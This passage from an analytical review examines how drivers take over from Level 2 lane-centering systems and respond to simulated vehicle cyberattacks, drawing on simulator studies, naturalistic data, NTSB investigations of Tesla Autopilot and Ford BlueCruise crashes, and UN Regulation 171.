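Recordings of ordinary driving can show how people take over when nobody has staged the event, but they rarely include a failure with a known starting time, which experiments give every driver. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The recordings came from an openpilot-based system, which either controlled the car or only recorded while the factory system controlled it. In about two-thirds of the takeovers, drivers took over from factory systems.

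The researchers excluded turns, lane changes and other planned maneuvers, and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so the disengagement could not have prompted the action. The driver's median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

Taking over did not immediately remove the danger. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

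Some takeovers may have followed silent failures. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the recorded signals omitted the vehicle visible in the video, registered it late or did not match it. The recordings do not show whether the factory system had missed the vehicle.

These data cannot give a reaction time for steering errors. The results concern the distance to the vehicle ahead, not the car's position in the lane, and nobody knows exactly when each problem began. The data also include only takeovers, so they leave out any failure the driver never noticed.

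### Steering back too far

A driver who responds in time can still leave the lane while correcting the car. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, this happened in nine trials (0.25%), each time after the participant had taken control. These participants had an average of 0.56 seconds left when they took over, so they may have acted too late to bring the car back rather than steered too far.

Participants typically made one large steering movement, which reached its greatest angle after an average of 0.64 seconds, and then several smaller ones. The less time they had left, the harder they steered. The size of the first movement was roughly proportional to the time left raised to the power of −0.85, so a driver with half as much time would turn the wheel

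2^0.85 = 1.8 times as far

When the car is close to the edge of the lane, the driver has to make a larger steering movement, which leaves less room for error. If the driver turns the wheel too far or holds the correction too long, the car may cross the lane and leave it on the other side.

Distraction can weaken or strengthen the steering correction. Participants who were counting letters steered about 12% less than others with the same time left. Mole and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which a visual distraction increased the maximum steering angle by about 15%. The drivers in that earlier study may have steered harder only because they reacted later and had more to correct.

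Some of the drivers in Phoenix reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped to steady the car. Witt and colleagues count these cases as good control, because the drivers had already acted and nobody began to swerve. But because of that help, the test does not show how every driver would have recovered alone. The car always drifted toward the shoulder, so overcorrecting would have taken it toward the neighboring lane, which the safety driver had made sure was clear.

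How quickly the system stops steering also matters. A driver pushing against the motor may suddenly turn the wheel too far if the motor stops pushing back. Witt and colleagues say the production version of their system reduces its torque slowly for greater stability. But during an attack, a slow reduction would keep pulling the car toward the false lane for a little longer.

Drivers may also handle the car less well after a period of automation. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which drivers responded later and made more aggressive avoidance maneuvers, apparently more so after longer periods of automation. It was unclear whether this happens in real driving, so the researchers ran a test-track study with 17 participants. In *Under pressure*, a simulator study of ransomware and a screen failure, steering also became less steady after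 drivers took over, with or without an announcement. But the study compared drivers' steering with automated steering, so part of the difference may be that people steer less smoothly than software.

A car could try to detect a poor correction as it happens. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* models a driver who judges distance imprecisely, reacts strongly to rapidly approaching objects and takes time to act on a decision. The model continuously adjusts these factors to the real driver's behavior. In tests with 41 people, it predicted dangerous takeovers earlier than versions without this adjustment.

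The paper suggests that the car could use such predictions to correct unsafe steering by the driver. During an attack on lane detection, this could make matters worse, because a driver who steers sharply back into the real lane would appear to be leaving the false one. A safety function that relied on the same lane detection might then resist the correction the driver needs to make.

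## Real drivers in simulated cyberattacks

The drivers in Leeds and Phoenix corrected steering errors that could have come from a fault or an attack. Other researchers have staged events modeled on cyberattacks, mostly in driving simulators, to see whether drivers notice and take over. A driver whose car is leaving its lane can respond without recognizing an attack, because they only have to see or feel that the car is going the wrong way, but these studies often treat recognition and response as one skill. The cause matters more afterwards, when the driver decides whether to switch the system back on.

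### Noticing without stopping

In the Colorado State University master's thesis *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 drivers aged 21 to 48 in a simulated Level 2 car. The car held its lane at 55 mph on a straight four-lane road. Participants knew that they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about cybersecurity. Each participant made four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each drive.

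Two attacks targeted the car. In one, a bright light repeatedly covered the windshield for five seconds at a time, blocking the driver's view and blinding the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds, the car would hit a person in the road unless the driver stopped it. In the other, the instrument panel kept going dark and coming back on. The remaining attacks targeted road infrastructure. Stickers kept the car from recognizing a stop sign, and the traffic lights at a busy intersection switched between red and green every two seconds.

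After each drive, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about what they had seen, including one about the attack.

| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped the car | Noticed it and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Instrument panel | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Traffic lights | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
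| All drives | 72 of 80 | 37 of 80 | 32 of 80 |

Drivers noticed the attack in 90% of drives but stopped in only 46%. In another nine drives they braked without stopping or changed lanes, and in the other 34 they did nothing, which led to nine crashes. Aliebrahimi used the car's speed and steering to tell whether and how drivers took over, but reports no reaction times. With the bright light, drivers had about half a minute to act, more than 30 times as long as the dirty road patch took to move a car out of its lane.

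Drivers who noticed the attack stopped in 32 of 72 drives (44%), and those who didn't notice it stopped in five of eight (63%). Eight drives are too few to show that noticing makes no difference. But three of the five people who missed the altered stop sign stopped anyway. According to Aliebrahimi, they did so because they noticed that the car wasn't going to stop.

Aliebrahimi considers stopping the safest response to all four attacks, because nobody should keep driving a compromised car. That makes sense for a driver who knows about the attack, but one who sees only a flickering instrument panel in a car that otherwise drives normally could reasonably suspect a loose connection. The seven people who noticed the blinding light and let the car continue are more worrying, because they couldn't see the road. Aliebrahimi attributes this to too much trust in the automation, which is plausible,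 although the study did not measure trust.

The flashing traffic lights made more drivers stop than any other simulated attack, perhaps because drivers know what can happen at an intersection without a steady green light. If familiarity helps, more drivers should act when the car drifts toward the lane line than when the instrument panel goes dark, because every driver has corrected a drift before.

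Aliebrahimi also concludes that cybersecurity knowledge makes drivers more aware of their situation. The evidence is a comparison of seven survey answers with the awareness scores from each of the four drives. Seven of these 28 comparisons were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 1.4 (28 × 0.05). The pattern is inconsistent, though, and one result may contain a misprint. Its F value of 1.2 with 4 and 11 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.36, not the reported 0.01.

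The awareness scores are also a poor guide to whether drivers take over, because most of the questions concerned details such as the color of the vehicle behind. Drivers averaged 2.05 out of 4 in the instrument-panel drive, where nobody stopped, but 1.70 at the flashing traffic lights, where 14 people stopped.

### A car that changes lanes by itself

In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) staged an attack that moved the car sideways, unlike the attacks described above. They tested 32 people aged 18 to 26 in a stationary Ford Fusion surrounded by screens, on a simulated road with a 35 mph speed limit. The participants apparently drove the car themselves, without lane centering.

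Each participant completed a normal drive and then experienced three attacks, always in the same order. First, a siren sounded with no emergency vehicle in sight. In the next drive, the car beeped and two warning lights came on. In the last, the experimenter took control and repeatedly moved the car from one lane to the other.

One group of participants received about ten minutes of training on the dangers of cyberattacks and how to respond. Another received warnings in the car, a third received both, and a control group received neither. During the lane changes, the warning "Your safety is compromised. Slow down and prepare to pull over" came about five seconds after the attack began. In an attack as fast as the dirty road patch, the car would have left its lane about four seconds before the warning.

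Training made drivers more likely to pull over. The researchers measured this with odds, the number of drives in which people pulled over divided by the number in which they did not. Their regression estimates the change in the logarithm of the odds, which converts to a multiplier as follows:

training only: e^1.89 = 6.6 times the odds of the control group

training and warnings: e^3.95 = 52 times the odds of the control group

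The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 6 to 475, so there is a clear effect of very uncertain size. The uncertainty is probably even greater than the interval suggests, because each person contributed three drives and the analysis apparently treats the drives as independent. Warnings alone drew drivers' eyes to the dashboard but did not significantly change how often they pulled over.

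Drivers may pull over without recognizing an attack, because they normally make way for a siren. Some participants pulled over, waited until the siren stopped, drove on and pulled over again when it restarted. The training also included the question of what participants would do if their car changed lanes by itself, which was one of the attacks. The trained drivers may have done better because they had rehearsed that attack and expected it.

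The steering data are more relevant to a lane-centering attack. In the lane-change drive, 25 of the 32 participants made large steering movements, including seven of the eight in the control group. Nobody did in the other two drives. An abrupt sideways movement therefore seems to make people steer even if nobody has told them about cyberattacks. It is less clear how well they steered, because the researchers recorded whether participants turned the wheel sharply but not whether they kept the car in its lane.

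Participants braked hard only four times during the lane changes. This fits Chen and colleagues' simulated driver, who steers back, better than Zhou and colleagues' simulated driver, who brakes in response to a steering attack. But the participants were probably already holding the wheel, and hands-free drivers might respond differently.

*The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the speeds and reaction times from the same experiment. Drivers generally slowed down when the car began to change lanes, even before any warning, but tended to speed up after the siren or the dashboard lights. Drivers who reported committing more deliberate traffic violations slowed down less.

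The reaction times for the lane changes are not directly comparable with the others because different actions counted as reactions. Even a glance at a mirror or a second hand on the wheel counted for the siren and the dashboard lights, but only pulling over counted for the lane changes. The measured reactions to the lane changes came about 19 seconds later than those to the siren, but a driver who grabbed the wheel immediately after a lane change and pulled over 20 seconds later would have a reaction time of 20 seconds.

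With training, drivers first reacted about 9 seconds sooner on average across the three attacks. Pulling over sooner could help a lot if malicious software in the car keeps interfering with the steering. Against the dirty road patch, the driver's first steering movement matters much more.

### Mistaking an attack for an accident

Drivers may correct the car and still be wrong about why it drifted. Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners online for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*. Of these, 43 watched a video of an automated car encountering a dirty road patch, and the other 57 watched one with an altered stop sign. The researchers asked them to imagine sitting in the car, ready to take over, and did not call the scenes attacks.

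Many people in the patch group realized the automation had made an error but tended to think the cause was accidental. One thought the mark on the road might have been black ice. They were less likely than the stop-sign group to suspect an attack, yet more willing to take over and more confident that they would have driven better than the car. Like the still-image survey by Sato and colleagues, these results don't show how quickly drivers would act on the road.

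A driver who mistakes the cause could still get into trouble after the first correction. A driver who suspects ice may steer too gently, since sharp steering on ice can make a car skid. One who assumes the system made a random error may switch it back on before the car has passed the patch, or use it on the same road the next day.

Drivers who recognize an attack may still not know what to do. In *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers’ Trust and Attitudes*, 37 people in a simulated automated car saw a ransomware message on the center screen. Their answers to open-ended questions covered what they thought the message was and what it might do to the car and its automated driving. An earlier study by Zhang, Petit and Roberts, which Aliebrahimi summarizes, exposed ten drivers to an unexplained horn, a check-engine light and a loss of vehicle control. Even participants who knew what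 was happening could misjudge the situation, and only half pulled over when the engine light came on.

### Explanations and newer training

People who watched the dirty-road video wanted the car to alert them, explain what was wrong and ask them to take over. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, tested whether explanations help in a simulated Level 3 car. Each participant experienced more than one level of reliability, while the type of attack and whether the car gave explanations varied between participants. In their preliminary results, the benefit of explanations appeared to depend on the type of attack. They give no figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

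The timing also makes these results hard to apply to lane centering. An explanation can help a Level 3 driver who has been looking away to catch up with the situation, but in a silent failure the car has nothing to explain. Even if a Level 2 car did detect the attack, a spoken explanation would probably come too late. At 150 words per minute, the 11-word warning used by Parker and colleagues takes

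11 / 150 × 60 = 4.4 seconds

A tone or a vibration in the steering wheel could alert the driver much sooner. The explanation could follow once the car is back under control, and might keep the driver from switching the system on again too early.

Drivers can be trained for cyberattacks whether or not the car can detect them. *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (Petkac, 2026), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, compared a training program called 3M with a placebo program. Participants then faced three types of cyberattack during simulated automated driving. Those trained with 3M looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily than the placebo group.

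The placebo meant that both groups went through a program before driving, which improves on the control group that Parker and colleagues used. If only one program dealt with cyberattacks, however, its participants would still have had more reason to expect an attack. Drivers can also have steadier control without correcting earlier. In a fast attack, a driver who waits two seconds and then steers smoothly may do worse than one who steers roughly after half a second.

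### What the simulators leave uncertain

With so few participants, rare behavior is easy to miss. Nobody in the Colorado study stopped when the instrument panel went dark, but if 14% of all drivers would stop, a sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Likewise, if one driver in 100 would do nothing while the car left its lane, a study of 32 people would have a 72% chance (0.99^32) of including no such driver.

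Participants also had reason to expect trouble. Only 20 of the 80 drives in Colorado came before the participant had experienced an attack, and the questionnaires after each drive asked about unusual events. In the experiment by Parker and colleagues, the lane changes came after two other attacks, and every attack began as the car entered the same straight section. Mole and colleagues added one second for surprised drivers, which is longer than the dirty road patch took on average to move a car out of its lane.

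Both simulators were stationary, so participants could not feel the car accelerate sideways. On a real road, drivers in an attack as fast as the patch would feel a sideways acceleration of nearly a fifth of gravity, which could make them steer before they saw the car approach the line. Missing this cue probably makes participants slower to react than drivers on the road, which at least partly offsets the speed they gain from expecting an attack. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without measuring both.

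Neither experiment timed a driver's first steering correction after an attack on lane centering. A test like the one in Phoenix, with a safety driver and an empty shoulder, could measure this by making the car drift as fast as the patch would. Each participant could provide only one surprised response, because after the first drift they would expect another.

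## Driver monitoring in two crash investigations: Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise

The drivers in Phoenix corrected an unannounced drift within a second and a half, but the safety driver triggered the drift only while those drivers were paying attention. On an ordinary drive, nobody confirms that the driver is attentive before the car drifts, so Level 2 cars monitor the driver and issue an alert when the driver seems to have stopped supervising.

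Investigations of three crashes, none involving an attack, show how well handing steering back to the driver works in everyday driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, examined a 2018 crash in which Tesla's Autopilot steered a car out of its lane toward a barrier, and two 2024 crashes in which cars using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles.

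### Torque, touch and gaze

Autopilot monitored torque, the twisting force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the weight of the hands is often enough to register, but a light touch may not be. A driver who is holding the wheel can therefore get an unnecessary alert. More dangerously, the system can fail to alert a driver who keeps a firm hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

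Touch sensors in the steering wheel rim reduce unnecessary alerts because the driver doesn't have to pull on the wheel. They typically detect a hand by how it changes an electric field, but they still measure only where the hands are.

A camera facing the driver can measure the direction of the eyes and head. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the system in the Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose camera sits on top of the steering column. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, instrument panel, central screen or footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield.

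Gaze is a closer measure of what a Level 2 driver is supposed to do, but it doesn't show whether the driver understands what is happening. In the test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues, some drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Ford's camera system checks only for distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. Drivers can also deceive every kind of monitoring.

### Time to the first alert

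These systems measure how long the driver's hands have been off the wheel or eyes off the road, not how far the car has drifted. The table compares the time to the first alert with the average of 0.9 seconds that the dirty road patch took to move a car out of its lane.

| System | What it monitors | Time to the first alert | Multiple of 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in the 2018 crash | Torque | 3 minutes | 200 |
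| BlueCruise with hands required | Torque | 15 s | 17 |
| BlueCruise in either mode | Gaze and head position | 5 s | 6 |
| BMW's simulated system in Phoenix | Looking away from the road | 3 to 5 s | 3 to 6 |

If a driver using BlueCruise looks away just as such an attack begins, the first alert will come about four seconds after the car has left its lane. An alert can arrive during the attack only if the driver happens to have been looking away for more than four seconds already. openpilot's timers have the same limitation.

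The stronger alerts come later still. In the 2018 crash, Autopilot's timer allowed three minutes without torque because the car was following another vehicle at more than 45 mph on a divided highway. The first alert was a flashing light on the instrument panel. A sound would have followed after 15 seconds and another 10 seconds later. If the driver ignored that one for 5 seconds, the car would sound a continuous chime and slow to a stop:

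3 min + 15 s + 10 s + 5 s = 3 min 30 s

At 65 mph, a car travels almost four miles in that time.

BlueCruise reacts sooner, giving the driver a visual alert and a chime after 5 seconds of looking away. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds after the visual alert. If the driver still doesn't look up, the system adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. This sequence could help if the driver has fallen unconscious, but it is far too slow to correct a steering attack.

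### Mountain View: six seconds without a correction

On the morning of March 23, 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving his Tesla Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. A gore, a paved triangle where cars are not supposed to drive, separated his lane from an exit lane to the left. The gore was 630 feet long and ended at a concrete barrier, with a crash attenuator in front to absorb the energy of a collision.

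The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds from data stored in the car.

| Time before impact | The car | The driver and the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | Follows another car at 64 to 66 mph | No warning |
| 5.9 s | Turns the steering wheel 5.6° to the left, 560 feet from the attenuator | No torque on the wheel, no warning |
| 3.9 s | Is fully inside the gore, 375 feet from the attenuator, and starts to speed up from 61.9 mph | No torque, no warning |
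| 0 s | Hits the attenuator at 70.8 mph | No steering or braking by the driver, no collision warning, no emergency braking |

When the car steered out of its lane, it no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, which stayed in the lane. It then sped up toward the 75 mph cruising speed the driver had set. A steering error can therefore also affect the car's speed, leaving the driver less time to react and making the collision more severe.

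The NTSB could not determine exactly why Autopilot turned left. Tesla's engineers thought it had briefly lost track of the lane, had detected a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The line on the right side, which separated the gore from the driver's lane, was worn and faded. Investigators attributed the error to limitations in the vision software. They found that a person could readily see the lines despite some glare from the sun.

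This was a silent failure much like one that an attacker might try to cause, but it developed more slowly than the patch attack. The car took about two seconds to move fully into the gore and almost four more to reach the attenuator. A driver who reacted as slowly as the slowest participant in Phoenix would still have had

5.9 − 1.44 = 4.5 seconds

to steer back or brake. The crash is therefore poor evidence about how fast an attentive driver can react, but good evidence that a driver may not react at all.

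The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. Phone logs showed that a strategy game was open in the foreground at the time of the crash. In the preceding 11.5 minutes, the phone had transferred an average of 204 kilobytes per minute, and online games typically use about 200. The logs don't show whether he was holding the phone, and the lack of detected steering torque doesn't prove that his hands were off the wheel, since a resting hand may not register. But even if he had a hand on the wheel and wasn't holding the phone, that wouldn't explain why he didn't brake or steer for almost six seconds with a clear view of the barrier.

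He also knew that Autopilot could steer this way. His family and a friend told investigators that it had steered toward the gore several times before. In 15 days of driving data, the NTSB found two such incidents, on February 27 and March 19. Each time, Autopilot steered left and the driver corrected it within two seconds, with his hands detected on the wheel. After the second incident, he texted his friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The data had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his usual route and schedule.

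The two earlier corrections show that this driver could handle the error when he was ready for it, but knowing about it did not keep him ready four days later. Phone logs show that he had also had the game open during his commute on March 19, so he may have been lucky that the car swerved while he was holding the wheel and watching. Tesla had argued that a driver should always be prepared to override Autopilot, and the car's earlier errors at the same place had warned this driver more clearly than a manual could.

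His earlier corrections might still have been too slow for the patch attack, which leaves a driver on a highway about 0.64 seconds to steer back. They came "within two seconds," which doesn't establish whether he responded that quickly.

### What the torque record missed

Autopilot was on for the last 19 minutes of the trip. It detected no torque on the steering wheel for 34.4% of the time it was active that morning. It gave the driver two visual alerts, one of which progressed to a sound. It gave no alerts in the final 15 minutes, although according to the sensor, his hands were off the wheel for more than 10 seconds several times.

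In the last minute before the crash, the system detected no torque for 43% of the time, or about 26 seconds. This did not trigger an alert either, because no single period without torque came close to three minutes. The final one had lasted about six seconds when the car hit the attenuator, so BlueCruise's 15-second torque timer would not have run out. A stricter timer could have helped only by changing how the driver behaved earlier in the drive.

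The NTSB concluded that torque is "an ineffective surrogate measure of driver engagement". It found that the probable causes of the crash were Autopilot's steering and the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the system. It also found that ineffective monitoring contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent. In 2017, the agency had asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. By the time of the report, only Tesla had not officially responded.

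A crushed attenuator beyond the lane line also contributed to his death. Eleven days earlier, another driver had hit it at more than 75 mph and survived, but nobody had repaired it since. The NTSB found that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the attenuator had been working.

Tesla later shortened the time before hands-off alerts. In June 2018, it also added an immediate hands-off alert for when the software detects unusual lane lines, or finds no valid lane and no car ahead to follow. The NTSB did not know whether this would have prevented the crash. An alert triggered by road conditions is more useful against a sudden failure than a timed one, but it would not help against the dirty road patch if the software classified the false lane as valid.

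By 2020, the NTSB had investigated three other crashes with Autopilot switched on. Two cars had driven under semitrailers crossing the road, and one had hit a parked fire truck after the vehicle ahead changed lanes. The NTSB found that the driver had stopped supervising in all four crashes. It argued that a hand on the wheel shows little about where the driver is looking. A camera therefore seems like the obvious improvement.

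### BlueCruise: two drivers who counted as attentive

In both Ford crashes, a camera was monitoring the driver. The cars stayed in their lanes and hit vehicles that had stopped there, so the crashes are not evidence about steering errors. They are relevant to steering attacks because the cars recorded where the drivers were looking, or at least the software's estimate of it.

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, following directions to a charging station, when his car hit a Honda stopped in the center lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there.

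Shortly after 3 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of both stopped cars.

The NTSB recovered the monitoring data from both Fords.

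| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45) |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 s | On the road for at most 0.4 s | On the road throughout |
| The system's assessment | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Likely distraction, according to the NTSB | Navigation screen | Cell phone |
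| Driver's response | None | None |

BlueCruise classed the San Antonio driver as attentive because it checked for a single long glance away from the road. Its five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected that the driver was looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief looks at the road in between. The car travelled about 500 feet in those five seconds, and he was looking away from the road for at least 4.6 of them.

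To detect this driver's inattention, the system would have needed to limit the total time spent looking away or require a minimum share of time looking at the road. A shorter limit on each glance would not have been enough. Ford's limit was 5 seconds, while NHTSA's voluntary guidelines for built-in devices recommend that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of no more than 2 seconds. Every one of this driver's recorded glances at the screen in the last five seconds would have met the 2-second limit. The guidelines also limit the total time spent looking away during a task to 12 seconds.

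The driver told police at the scene that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed both statements, since a driver who keeps glancing up can easily feel that he is watching the road. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people when they would take over from an attacked car.

The Philadelphia crash showed a different weakness in driver monitoring. Ford's software did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at something in front of it. The camera's only image of the driver, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her with both eyes open, facing forward and holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. She had also been drinking, and cannabis may have impaired her further, but the system was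 not built to detect impairment.

In both cases, the software classified the driver as attentive at the critical moment. If an attack had turned the wheel then, that classification would have been no evidence that the driver could respond.

Even drivers who were watching had trouble with the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio, a driver traveling without cruise control changed lanes just in time to avoid the Honda and did not remember seeing any lights on it. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the two stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barrier. Better attention would have given the Ford drivers a chance to avoid their crashes, but would not have guaranteed it.

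The cars' safety functions were little help. At speeds above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles it has never detected moving, to avoid braking suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to brake reliably in such conditions.

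### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB (2026) concluded at a public meeting on March 31, 2026, that overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. It found that Ford's monitoring did not effectively limit distraction. It also criticized Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and at up to 20 mph above the speed limit, even with the function that adjusts the car's speed to the limit.

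Two weeks later, the NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation. It asked Ford to improve driver monitoring in its new vehicles. The system should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time. It should also distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same direction, such as a phone. Its alerts should engage more than one of the driver's senses and be timed to minimize how long the driver looks away from the road. The agency asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars capable of Level 2 automation.

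The first two changes correspond closely to what went wrong in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and they would also make a driver more likely to be watching when an attack begins. But the NTSB doesn't specify how many glances are too many or how soon an alert should come, so a carmaker could follow the wording and still choose a lenient limit. The recommendations are also not legally binding.

The NTSB also made recommendations about speed limits, and it wants Ford to keep BlueCruise from running without emergency braking. It wants cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes and to record driver alerts and system faults, including faults in lane centering. Nobody can judge how often driver monitoring fails if carmakers don't know about the crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later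 from the NTSB.

Better records would help less after an attack on lane detection, because a silent failure produces no fault to record. Images of the road would be more useful, but in Philadelphia the car's module saved only one per second, starting two seconds before impact, at 120 by 160 pixels. In San Antonio, the same type of module saved nothing, possibly because the crash cut its power. Investigators could easily miss a patch on the road that the car had passed several seconds earlier.

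Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported. According to Shepardson, a reporter who covered the findings, Ford also pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the Mach-E drivers and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

This reply doesn't address the NTSB's main criticism, which is about the system's design rather than a broken part. Even when the monitoring works exactly as Ford designed it, it can classify a driver as attentive who has barely looked at the road for five seconds. Police checked the Ford driver at the scene of the San Antonio crash and found no signs of intoxication, so alcohol doesn't explain that crash.

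The NTSB also blamed the regulator, NHTSA. Board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, Shepardson reported. NHTSA replied that it had three pending BlueCruise investigations and would review the recommendations.

### Whether alerts keep drivers attentive

Alerts get drivers to respond in the moment. On the San Antonio trip, BlueCruise twice prompted the driver to put his hands on the wheel when it switched out of hands-free mode, and each time it detected his hands within two seconds. He also received alerts to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He must have looked up after the second one, because the system classified him as attentive again three seconds later. But by then he was spending most of his time looking at the screen.

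According to the camera, the Philadelphia driver was looking at the road again within three seconds of her last alert. The Mountain View driver also responded to his alerts, then went 15 minutes without another. Both drivers did what their car's sensor required, but neither kept paying attention to the road.

These records come only from drivers who crashed. When an alert makes a driver put the phone away for the rest of the trip, the NTSB has no crash to investigate, so the three cases show how alerts can fail but not how often.

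Experiments have produced more favorable results. In a 2015 NHTSA study that the NTSB cites, drivers were more attentive when the system prompted them after 2 seconds of disengagement than after 7. When the car changed lanes unexpectedly, alerts that combined two senses, such as sight and sound, were better at getting drivers to regain control than alerts that used only one. The first result supports earlier alerts, but even a two-second prompt comes more than a second after the patch has moved a car out of its lane. Combined alerts help only if the car detects that it is leaving its lane.

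Monitoring also has to counteract the drop in attention during partial automation that ISO describes. Fox 5 Atlanta's *NTSB scrutinizes Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes* reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called systems like BlueCruise "convenience features" and warned that drivers are more likely to lose focus while using them. Some of this inattention may come from drivers who switch the automation on because they already want to do something else. The reason doesn't affect safety during an attack, since the driver is looking away in both cases.

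Independent ratings put some pressure on carmakers to improve driver monitoring. IIHS and its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, already use stricter performance tests for monitoring, and the NTSB cites them as evidence that a US standard is urgently needed. These tests can show whether a system detects a distracted driver and issues alerts on time, but finding out whether the alerts change how much drivers watch the road requires studying them over weeks or months of driving.

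A rough calculation shows how much better monitoring could help against a fast attack. Suppose that an attack like the patch begins at a random moment while the driver is looking away, and that the driver notices nothing until looking up. The driver then has to act within 0.64 seconds of the start, and even the fastest participant in Phoenix took 0.42 seconds to respond. The glance would have to end in the first 0.22 seconds of the attack. For a glance that lasts G seconds, the chance of that is

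0.22 / G

This gives 4% for a five-second glance and 11% for a two-second one. Shortening the longest glances from five seconds to two therefore does little for a driver who is looking away when the attack begins. Getting drivers to look away less often would help more, because a driver who is already watching has the full 0.64 seconds to respond. Some attentive drivers would still need more time, as the slowest in Phoenix took 1.44 seconds.

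## What the regulations require of the handoff

No US rule limits how long a driver can look away, so Ford chose BlueCruise's five-second limit itself. In Europe and Japan, the limit is roughly five seconds under UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". A carmaker has to convince a government authority that a model complies before selling it, a process called type approval. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, notes that these rules apply in the EU, Russia and Japan but not in the United States or Canada.

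The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the negotiations. The first major amendments, called the 01 series, became binding on September 26, 2025 (United Nations, 2025). They let a system start maneuvers by itself, skip the reminders to hold the wheel, or both (UNECE, *UN R171*, 2024). The parties to the 1958 agreement behind these regulations adopted a 02 series in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). If countries have six months to object, as they did with the 01 series, the 02 series cannot become binding before December 2026.

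### Taking back the steering

The original version gives the driver the right to override the system or switch it off at any time. Turning the wheel must override the lane centering, and the force this takes must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. On a steering wheel 38 centimeters across, that is a torque of

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m

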